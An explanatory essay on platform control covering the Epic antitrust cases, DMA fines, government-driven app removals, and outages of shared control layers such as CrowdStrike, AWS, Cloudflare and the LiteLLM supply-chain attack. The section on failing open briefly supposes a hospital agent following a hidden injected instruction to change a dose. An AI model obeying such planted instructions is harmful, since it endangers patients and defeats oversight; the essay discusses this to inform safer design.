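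The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld most of the trial court's judgment in Epic's case against Apple in April 2023. It agreed that Apple could compete with Android by selling a more tightly controlled phone to people who want one. Epic had to identify a less restrictive arrangement that would work almost as well without costing much more. It proposed the arrangement Apple uses on the Mac, but had not shown how human review would fit into it or how Apple would be paid for checking apps sold outside its store. The argument about consumer choice depends on Android remaining less tightly controlled, which is less certain now that Google is tightening its own rules.

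Apple lost on one point, the anti-steering rule. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule broke California's unfair competition law because it hid information customers needed to compare prices. She ordered Apple to let developers include links and buttons to other ways to pay. The order took effect in January 2024, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal.

Apple then allowed links but charged 27 percent on anything a user bought within seven days of following one, so a developer who also paid a card processor about 3 percent saved nothing. It also restricted the links' design and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt. She concluded from internal documents that Apple had chosen the fee and the wording of the warning to discourage users from leaving, and she found that a finance executive had lied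 under oath. She banned Apple from charging any commission on purchases made through outside links.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but rejected the permanent ban on commissions, and sent the case back for the judge to set a permissible fee. Apple appealed again. The 2021 order did not mention commissions, and Apple argues that a court cannot punish it for violating an order's "spirit". According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026), Epic replies that Apple broke the text as well, because a fee that high effectively prohibited what the order allowed.

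The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide this question. It declined to consider Apple's other complaint, that the order should protect only Epic and not every developer (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.*, 2026). In November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft supported the contempt ruling (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). The case was still pending at the start of December. If Apple wins, judges will have to list in their orders every fee, warning and extra step that a platform owner might use to get around them.

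### Epic v. Google

The jury in the case against Google decided unanimously in December 2023 that the company had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution and in-app payments. Google lost more heavily than Apple, although Android was the more open system. Other companies make most Android phones. Google had paid manufacturers and game developers to favour its store, and the jury saw the contracts. Apple, which makes all iPhones itself, had no need for such deals.

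In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and to give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google objected that this would endanger users. Donato allowed the company to screen rival stores for security and illegal content and to charge a reasonable fee for the work, but Google must prove its requirements are strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2025.

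Google and Epic then negotiated a settlement with milder terms. The economist Nancy Rose of MIT, advising the court, thought the settlement was unlikely to help rival stores soon match Google Play's large base of users and developers. The two companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, as Tsai (2026) recounts in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*. Google opened its store to rivals on 22 July. Developers who don't want their apps in the rivals' catalogues can opt out.

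Three weeks later Donato held a hearing on how well this was working, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*. Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps", and the results included Walmart but no rival app store. Users who did find one had to press "View" before an "Install" button appeared, a step ordinary apps did not require. Donato ordered Google to fix the search for any phrase that was even 70 percent right, and to remove the extra steps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google ordered to remove scary warnings when installing third-party app stores*, reports that the court called these steps "anticompetitive friction". The stores had already met Google's security requirements, so an extra tap was unlikely to make them safer. Donato had to rule on search wording and button order because such small obstacles can defeat a general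 order to open a store.

### The European cases

In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion under ordinary competition law for anti-steering rules that stopped music streaming services such as Spotify from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions. In April 2025 it fined Apple another €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which requires gatekeepers to let developers of all kinds steer customers elsewhere free of charge. The Commission found that Apple had not shown that its restrictions were necessary and proportionate. Apple changed its terms and appealed.

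The European Commission fined Google €430 million under the DMA over its app store on 23 July 2026, alongside a larger fine over its search engine (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It found that Google prevented developers from freely promoting offers outside Google Play and charged too much, for too long, on the sales that followed. The Commission accepted that Google may charge a fee for bringing a developer a new customer. It gave Google 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover, but said that Google's recent changes were good progress.

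In the oldest of the European cases, which concerned Google's contracts with phone makers, the EU Court of Justice upheld a fine of €4.1 billion on 2 July 2026. As Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) explain in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, a manufacturer that wanted Google's app store had to install Google's search and browser too. It also had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising not to sell any phone with an incompatible version of Android. Google defended these agreements as a way to keep Android consistent. That defence has some merit, because an app or a security fix may fail on a version of Android that its author never tested. But the agreements covered all of a manufacturer's phones, including those without Google's apps, and so kept rival versions of Android from finding anyone to sell them. The lower court had found too little evidence to justify Google's conduct,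 and the Court of Justice let that finding stand. It also held that the Commission did not have to prove what the market would have looked like without the contracts.

Much of the difference between these results comes from who bore the burden of proof. In *Epic v. Apple*, Apple showed that its control of the store had some security benefit, and Epic then failed to prove that a looser system would work nearly as well. Under the DMA and Donato's order, the platform owner must show that a restriction is necessary. The security defence has worked best for app review. Both American courts left the owners free to screen for malware, and the DMA allows measures that are strictly necessary to protect the phone. Neither the courts nor the Commission accepted security as a reason for hiding lower prices from customers.

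### Prices, entry and malware since 2024

In March 2026, Google announced the end of its standard 30 percent Play Store fee. It now charges 20 percent on purchases in newly installed apps, plus 5 percent if the developer uses Google's payment system in Europe or the United States, according to Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute*. The fee for subscriptions is 10 percent. The cuts reached Europe and the United States first and will extend to the rest of the world by September 2027, according to Google's *A new era for choice and openness*.

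It is less clear that customers pay lower prices. A 2025 study by the consultancy Analysis Group found that prices stayed the same or rose for about nine products in ten in the three months after developers moved to Apple's lower commissions in the EU. Apple paid for the study, and three months is a short time in which to expect price changes from companies that often set one price for many countries. Some customers gained directly. Epic gives back part of what players spend through its own payment system, and within days of the 2025 contempt ruling Amazon added a button to its Kindle app for the iPhone that leads to its web shop.

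New app stores have struggled. In the EU, Apple at first charged many developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million, which made popular free apps expensive to offer in other stores. Setapp Mobile, one of the first alternative stores for the iPhone, closed in February 2026, citing Apple's complicated terms. Epic reported 29 million installs of its mobile store by the end of 2024, against a goal of 100 million. In the United States, Aptoide was still the only rival store listed in Google Play in late October 2026, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Begins Certifying Registered App Stores For Android* (2026).

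On 1 December 2026, Google began a voluntary programme for rival app stores in most countries outside the United States and Europe. A store that joins can install apps with one tap and update them in the background, as Google Play does. It must pay Google $10,000 a year, submit copies of all its apps and follow Google's rules on malware, copyright and illegal content. Joining makes it easier for a store to compete with Google Play, but Google still sets the rules for that competition.

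No malware outbreak on iPhones is known to have come from the EU's alternative stores. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people use those stores and Apple still notarizes everything they sell. Google likewise screens the stores it admits, and its verification rule will cover their developers. The openings since 2024 have therefore tested having several stores under one company's security check, and they provide little evidence about phones with several independent checkers. The American opening of Google Play, potentially the largest, was only four months old at the end of November 2026, too recent for useful infection figures.

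## Governments that act through the app store, 2017 to 2026

A government can control an app store without owning it. Where iPhones accept apps only from Apple, officials who want an app removed can persuade or compel Apple instead of finding the developer, who may live abroad, or searching people's phones. Apple then removes the app from that country's store, and copies already on people's phones get no more updates.

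Officials can press the company that runs an app store by outlawing an app, or by requiring the app's maker to hold a licence that few foreigners can get. They can also threaten to shut the company out of their market, or threaten its staff. A 2021 Russian law made large foreign internet companies open local offices, which gave the authorities employees they could arrest.

Apple has defended its compliance by citing the threat of losing the market. It stopped selling devices in Russia in March 2022 but kept the App Store running there. In late 2024 it said that disobeying Russian law could leave it unable to run the store, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). The argument has some force, because Russians with iPhones would lose updates for every app they use if the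 store closed. But they would lose so much only because Apple gives them no other source of apps, so having a single store makes it easier for governments to obtain Apple's compliance and for Apple to justify it.

### VPN apps in China and a protest map in Hong Kong

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so she can open websites that her country blocks. In January 2017 China announced that VPN services needed government approval. In late July Apple began removing unapproved VPN apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that the apps contained content illegal in China. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said the company would rather not remove them but followed the law wherever it did business. Apple later told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps that year.

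Determined users could still open an Apple account registered abroad, or type a VPN server's details into the iPhone's settings. Both take knowledge that most people lack, so the removals probably worked best on casual users.

The Hong Kong case of October 2019 involved no published order. HKmap.live used reports from the public to show protesters and bystanders where the police were. Apple rejected the app, then approved it. The Communist Party's *People's Daily* attacked the company for approving it, and within about two days Apple removed the app. Apple said the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people were using the map to ambush officers and to rob residents where no police were nearby. It also said the app broke local law, but did not name the law. A Hong Kong legislator disputed Apple's account, pointing out that many people used the map to avoid getting caught in clashes.

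### Russia's election app and its VPN apps

The team of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned Russian opposition leader, used an app to recommend the candidate in each district most likely to beat the ruling party. A Moscow court banned Navalny's organisations as extremist in June 2021, and Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, demanded that Apple and Google remove the app. Both companies kept the app available for weeks, but removed it on 17 September, the first of three days of voting in the parliamentary election, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute named employees. The *Washington Post* reported the following year that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison.

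Russia's later campaign against VPN apps relied more on routine demands. In July 2024, Apple removed about 25 of them from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. Novaya Gazeta Europe counts about 98 VPN apps among the 190 apps that Apple removed in Russia from 2022 to 2024, as well as apps from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. Losing updates is especially damaging for a VPN because its maker has to keep changing it to get past new blocks.

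A company with less at stake could refuse. In June 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, withdrew several anti-censorship add-ons in Russia at Roskomnadzor's demand, then restored them within days after complaints.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up in the United States

ICEBlock let iPhone users report nearby agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. In September 2025 a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas, killing two detainees. Apple removed the app on 2 October. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) opens with a statement by Pamela Bondi, then Attorney General, announcing that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding" the removal. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks.

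The two sides disagree about the danger. In a letter to Apple, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) said that the gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the shooting. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, found "no evidence" that the gunman had used such apps. Raskin had extended an inquiry to Apple and Google in June, according to *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). Apple replied in July that it had removed the app because of concerns, including the administration's, about agents' safety.

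Apple had also yielded to informal pressure from Democrats. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, recalls that in 2011 Democratic senators asked Apple to remove apps that warned drivers of drink-driving checkpoints. Apple first defended the apps as good for public safety, then banned them after a Senate hearing.

Joshua Aaron, who made ICEBlock, sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, connects the suit to two 2024 Supreme Court decisions on "jawboning", the practice of informally pressing companies to suppress speech. One confirmed that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone's speech. The other made such cases hard to bring, because a plaintiff must show that the removal resulted from the officials' pressure rather than the company's own choice.

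The government's defence rests largely on that second point. It argues that Apple had its own reasons for removing the app. MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster* quotes the government's objection that Aaron offers only "conclusory allegations" about what officials said to Apple. Aaron's lawyers answer that Bondi publicly took credit for the removal. In its letter to Raskin, Apple mentions the administration's concerns but presents the removal as a safety decision, so the letter could help either side. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026, more than 13 months after Apple removed the app.

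A parallel case over Eyes Up, an app for keeping and sharing videos of ICE operations, moved faster. Apple also removed Eyes Up from its store in October 2025, and the app's maker sued in Chicago in February 2026 together with the founder of a Facebook group. On 17 April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding removals and hinting at prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. His *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbade officials to take any action, "formal or informal", to press Apple over Eyes Up. It also required the government's lawyers to notify each person at Apple whom officials had contacted about ICE-monitoring apps of the order.

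On 12 November 2026 the government agreed to make the ban permanent, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) also reports the settlement. The injunction protected Eyes Up but not ICEBlock, and it did not require Apple to restore Eyes Up. Because the First Amendment restrains only the government, a store owner that removed an app under pressure may choose to keep excluding it.

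### Whether other sources kept the apps in use

HKmap.live is the clearest case of an app that survived removal from Apple's store. Its website kept working, iPhone users could add it to their home screens, and the Android version stayed in Google's store. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, so, as Tsai points out, its removal from one store would eventually kill it. Aaron told the court that he had abandoned plans for an Android version after four officials publicly warned that he was under investigation. Such warnings can deter a developer from publishing even on an open platform.

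In Russia, the Navalny team's supporters with Android phones could install the app from a file, but the removal came on the first day of voting, leaving little time to tell them how. The team also posted its recommendations on YouTube, Google Docs and Telegram. Officials targeted those copies too, and Telegram suspended the team's automated account. Users had more time to respond to the VPN removals. Google left most VPN apps in its Russian store in 2024, and Android users could download others directly, which gave them an advantage over iPhone users. Roskomnadzor could still block VPN connections on the network.

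A second source therefore helps most when people already know about it and the government cannot quickly block it. Google's new verification rule may weaken this protection on Android, because a government could ask Google to withdraw a developer's registration. New users would then face the 24-hour wait wherever they got the app.

### What the yearly counts include

In the second half of 2018, governments asked Apple to remove 634 apps, 626 of them at China's request, according to MacRumors (2019). Apple's later annual reports count the apps it removed on government demand:

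| Year | Russia | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1,435 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1,285 |
| 2024 | 171 | 1,307 |
| 2025 | 1,213 | 196 |

The Russian figures come from Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026). Russia accounted for more than half of the 2,045 apps that Apple removed worldwide at governments' request in 2025. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* shows that these were only about 1.2 percent of the 166,899 apps the company removed for all reasons.

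A drop in removals of unlicensed games could explain the entire fall in China's app removals from 2024 to 2025, so the fall does not necessarily mean that censorship eased. According to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, 1,131 of the Chinese removals in 2024 were games without the licence that China requires. The other 176 removals that year were slightly fewer than China's total for 2025.

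In these counts, a VPN with a million users carries the same weight as an unlicensed card game. Apple publishes the agency and law behind the demands, but not the names of the apps. The annual figures cover removals, so they do not show how often Apple refused. They also exclude apps that developers withdrew, or never submitted because they expected a ban.

Informal pressure is the most serious omission. Apple's 2025 figure for the United States is 39 apps, all from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It does not include ICEBlock and the similar apps that Apple removed that October. The 2025 report lacks an earlier category that might have covered them. For the first half of 2021, Apple's *Platform Policy Violation Takedown Requests Received* separately counted requests in which a government alleged a breach of Apple's own rules, along with any appeals to a court or agency.

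Anyone who searches the app store can see that an app is missing. With a mediation layer for AI agents, a government could ask for something much less visible, such as a rule that stops assistants from forwarding a certain link. Every app would stay in place, and users would notice only that the assistant had failed at a task.

### The case for government removal and four tests

States also use this power for purposes that few people would oppose. In 2025 financial regulators in South Korea and Japan had Apple remove the apps of cryptocurrency exchanges that had not registered with them. The exchanges were abroad, and the store was the only party the regulators could reach. A court that finds an app spreading malware or images of child abuse should not have to wait for the app's anonymous maker to appear before ordering its removal. If no state could give orders to a store owner, the owner's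 private rules would override laws that voters can change.

This argument supports some power to order removals, but not every use of it. Apple already removes most fraudulent apps without a government demand. It removed 38,315 this way in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025), and 90,608 in 2025. Government orders are most needed where the store owner has no rule of its own or disagrees with the law, but abuse is also most likely in those cases.

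Four tests help to separate lawful regulation from capture:

1. An authority publishes an order that names the app, the law and the reasons.
2. The developer can appeal to an independent body that has the power to get the app restored.
3. The order applies only in the authority's own territory.
4. The order goes no further than the harm requires. It should target an illegal function, for example, before it removes a whole app.

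The removal of ByteDance's apps met the first three tests reasonably well. Congress passed a public law, the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and the apps stayed available outside the United States. Their return was less orderly, because Apple restored them in February under an executive order that suspended enforcement, while the law and its heavy fines had not been repealed. Apple therefore depended on the administration's goodwill some months before Bondi's demand, though nothing shows that this influenced its decision on ICEBlock.

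The Russian VPN removals and ICEBlock fail in different places:

| Test | VPN apps in Russia, 2024 | ICEBlock, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published order | Partly: the regulator cited a law, but Apple published no list of apps | No: Bondi announced a demand but no order |
| Independent appeal | On paper only, because Russian courts seldom overrule the censor | Partly: Aaron could sue the officials, but had no ruling after 11 months |
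| Limited territory | Yes: Russian store only | Yes in practice: the app tracked US agents |
| Narrow target | No: a VPN also protects ordinary private and business traffic | No: Apple removed the whole app, including lawful reports |

Requiring a published order would have exposed the weakness of the American demand. Tsai quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who observed that nobody, not even Bondi, claimed that any part of ICEBlock was illegal. The same requirement would do little to restrain Russia, which can pass whatever law it needs and cite it correctly. Russia lacks the safeguard of an independent court, which Apple cannot supply. Apple could, however, publish the names of the apps it removes and record informal demands alongside formal ones, which would at least let outsiders apply the tests.

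## When a shared control layer fails, 2003 to 2026

When Apple removed apps for governments, its control layer worked as Apple intended. A control layer can also harm people when it breaks down or an attacker takes it over, and the damage grows with the number of machines that rely on it.

### The monoculture paper and its critics

A monoculture is farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to computers. Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so an attack that worked on one PC would probably work on most others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft in competition cases, published the paper.

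Geer and his six co-authors worried most about cascade failure, in which an attack spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. The Slammer worm had spread this way because nearly every computer it reached had the same weaknesses. Spare copies of a system protect against random faults, such as a broken disk, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. Only a mixture of different systems limits the damage from such a flaw. Geer and his co-authors therefore proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry.

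Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the paper came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The technology writer Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed about the risk but found the paper unsatisfactory. Florian Weimer, in another mailing-list message headed *RE*, wanted companies with uniform computers to spend enough on protecting them before paying for diversity. He complained that most such companies took no countermeasures. The paper itself contains evidence for his view, because a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck.

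Geer (2003) continued the comparison with farming in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, arguing that a monoculture can survive but needs ever more energy and fertiliser. In March 2006 Microsoft announced an easier way to get some diversity. Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code in memory, so that an attack written for one machine would often fail on the next. This hinders attackers who need to know where things are in memory, but it doesn't protect against a bad rule or a faulty update that every machine receives.

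### What sharing a check does to the odds

Suppose 100 services each run their own check. Each check is down 0.1 percent of the time, or just under nine hours a year, and the failures are independent. Let *K* be the number of services down at a random moment. Then:

- With separate checks, the expected value of *K* is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance that all are down is 0.001^100 = 10^−300.
- With one shared check, the expected value of *K* is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the chance that all are down is 0.001.

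| | 100 separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of services down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all are down | 10^−300 | 0.1% |

Sharing a check leaves the average downtime unchanged but puts all of it into the same nine hours. Whether that is worse depends on what people can do in the meantime. Ambulances can take patients elsewhere when one hospital's systems stop, but not when every hospital's systems do. As a rough model, suppose that *K* simultaneous failures cause *K*² units of harm. The expected harm is then about 0.11 with separate checks and 0.001 × 100² = 10 with a shared one, about 91 times as much.

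A shared check is better for tasks that need many services at once. An agent that needs all 100 services could work 99.9 percent of the time with a shared check, but only about 90.5 percent of the time with separate ones. Even moving a meeting, which requires a mail app and a calendar, fails slightly less often with one check than with two.

The figure of 10^−300 also depends on the checks failing independently. A hundred organisations may buy their checks from the same supplier, run them in the same data centre or install the same update. If just 1 percent of each check's downtime has a cause common to all of them, the chance of a total failure is about 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^−5. That is a hundred times lower than with one shared check, but far higher than 10^−300.

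### Failing closed and failing open

The harm from an outage also depends on what the system does when the mediation layer is down. Suppose a hospital uses agents to fetch records, order tests and send prescriptions to its pharmacy. If the layer fails closed, the agents stop and the staff go back to telephones and paper, which they may have little practice using. If it fails open, the agents keep working, but nothing stops one that has mixed up two patients or followed a hidden instruction to change a dose.

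If the check that approves transfers in a payment system fails closed, shops cannot take money and employers cannot pay wages. If it fails open, fraudulent transfers go through, and some cannot be reversed. Failing open also gives thieves a reason to attack the check, because anyone who can disable it can choose when the system is unguarded. Failing closed gives a similar opportunity to saboteurs and extortionists who want to stop all payments.

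Designers can choose different behaviour for different actions during an outage. When a card network cannot reach a customer's bank, it can approve small purchases under limits that the bank set in advance. Many hospital drug cabinets let a nurse take certain medicines in an emergency before a pharmacist has reviewed the order, and the cabinets record each such withdrawal. A mediation layer that fails could likewise keep allowing agents to read records while holding back prescriptions and large payments. Each machine would then need its own copy of the emergency rules. That copy may be out of date, the same weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembered permissions.

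### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches what programs do on a company's computers and can block malicious ones. On Windows, part of it runs as a driver inside the kernel, where an error can stop the entire machine. CrowdStrike updates the software itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends small content files that describe new methods of attack, and in July 2024 these went to all customers without a staged rollout.

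CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in one kind of content file:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first four rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it.
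3. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there. The program that validated new rules assumed that all 21 items would exist, and passed it.
4. On customers' machines, the driver tried to read the 21st item, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total. The damage was large because many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services, such as the hospitals and airlines mentioned in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity the fateful tradeoff underlying the CrowdStrike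 incident* (2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion in losses.

The same analysis puts CrowdStrike's share of the market for this kind of software at about 20 percent. A limit like the 50 percent Geer and colleagues proposed would not have applied to CrowdStrike if regulators had measured share across the whole market. They would have had to look at each critical industry separately, and at security software as well as operating systems.

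Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. The driver loads early when Windows starts, so many of these machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each one in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online. CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, made the driver check the length of the list, and begun to release content files in stages, and customers can decide when to accept them.

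### The dispute over the Windows kernel

Apple does not give outside security companies full access to its kernel, and its computers kept working. According to TechSpot, Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission legally prevented it from restricting access in the same way.

In 2006, Microsoft planned to keep other companies' software from modifying the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista. Symantec, then the largest maker of antivirus software, complained to EU regulators that this would limit competition. Microsoft agreed to give security companies technology for access to the kernel, according to a 2006 report quoted by Stratechery.

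In its undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised that the programming interfaces "called on by Microsoft Security Software Products" would be available to rival products too. The clause requires equal access and does not mention the kernel, so Microsoft could have complied by moving its own security products out of the kernel and offering everyone the same, safer interfaces. That would have taken a lot of work and might have weakened its products for a time. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking from December 2019 with a year's notice, although ordinary competition law would still have applied.

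A Commission spokesperson said that Microsoft had raised no security concerns with it before or after the crash, according to Table.Media's *Microsoft mishap* (2024). Computer Weekly also notes that Microsoft had not raised the danger publicly before 2024. The record therefore supports only a weak version of Microsoft's claim. Pressure from regulators helped keep rivals in the kernel for as long as Microsoft's own products were there, but Microsoft chose to keep its own products in the kernel.

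CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that the company needs kernel access to protect a computer early in start-up, before ordinary programs are running. It also describes moving some functions out of the kernel as Windows offered alternatives. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) promised more of these alternatives. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a new platform that lets security products run outside the kernel and said it would give some partners, including CrowdStrike, a preview in July. Microsoft also developed a way to send repairs to PCs that cannot start.

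A security program that crashes outside the kernel normally leaves the rest of the computer running. The machine fails open until the program restarts, and an attacker may exploit that gap, but a hospital can still admit patients. Moving security programs out of the kernel also makes security companies more dependent on Microsoft, which designs the new interfaces and sells a competing product. An expert quoted by Computer Weekly had asked whether Microsoft would use the crash to push customers towards its own security software. The equal-access rule guards against this if Microsoft's product has to use the same interfaces as its competitors' products.

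### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

The CrowdStrike crash followed a faulty release, but a shared layer can also fail without a recent change. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its own services depend on DynamoDB, a database that programs find through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes how the database's address disappeared.

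A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in different locations and apply the plans. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied that plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one. Relying on its outdated check, the slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted during cleanup. That removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that the automation could not repair.

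AWS had three Enactors so that one could fail without stopping the service. All three ran the same design, and the fault came from an interaction between two of them, so the spare copies contributed to the failure. This is a stronger form of the point Geer and colleagues made about redundancy.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all at once, it fell so far behind that its attempts expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but later network connection problems further delayed recovery. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, although virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy.

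Several of the affected services control who may do what, so they are the closest part of this case to a mediation layer. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS console for about an hour and a half, and some failures reached regions outside Virginia. Customers everywhere who used one kind of login for Redshift, another database, could not run queries because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia.

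The failure of AWS's support site shows that a rule for failing open or closed when a check is unavailable does not help if the check is running but gives wrong answers. AWS had designed the site to skip a check on customers' accounts if the checking system did not respond. On 20 October the system responded with invalid answers, and the site turned away legitimate users for almost three hours.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity an automatic safety mechanism can remove at once.

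### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors. They pass on ordinary requests and filter out attacks, so the company runs something very like a mediation layer for a large part of the web. One module scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can write rules that block requests with bad scores. The scoring model relies on a file of traits that Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network.

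At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access more precise. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which enlarged a file that normally listed about 60 traits (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that handles traffic had room for 200, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Visitors to many websites saw an error page from about 11:20.

At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file sent out every five minutes could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped new files from going out, restored an old one by hand and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

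When Cloudflare's software failed, the newer version returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore also blocked many real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can reach a company's internal applications, failed closed. Most people trying to log in could not, though those already logged in could carry on, and nobody got through without authentication.

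Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard either, because its login page used another Cloudflare product that had stopped working. This meant they could not change the settings of the failing service. The emergency controls for a mediation layer should not depend on that layer.

When a check fails closed, people often find ways around it. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask after an outage, including who had approved emergency changes to their routing and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. Some of these workarounds could outlast the outage, leaving the company less protected than before.

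Cloudflare said it would treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across the network. It had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025*, 2025).

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent these files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The files contained data rather than new program code, and both companies released them with less caution than they would a new program. The rules of an agent mediation layer are also data, and its operator will want to change them quickly when someone discovers a new form of prompt injection.

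### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that gives a company's programs a single route to AI models from many providers. Such a gateway often holds the keys for all the providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software.

The malicious code looked for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the two versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI blocked them. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the period at 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads. Version 1.82.8 could start stealing data during installation, before anybody used the gateway. A bug also made it launch ever more copies of itself, which is how people noticed the attack.

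The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for security weaknesses. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that their build system automatically accepted new versions of Trivy, which attackers had compromised a few days earlier. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, even though it didn't need them.

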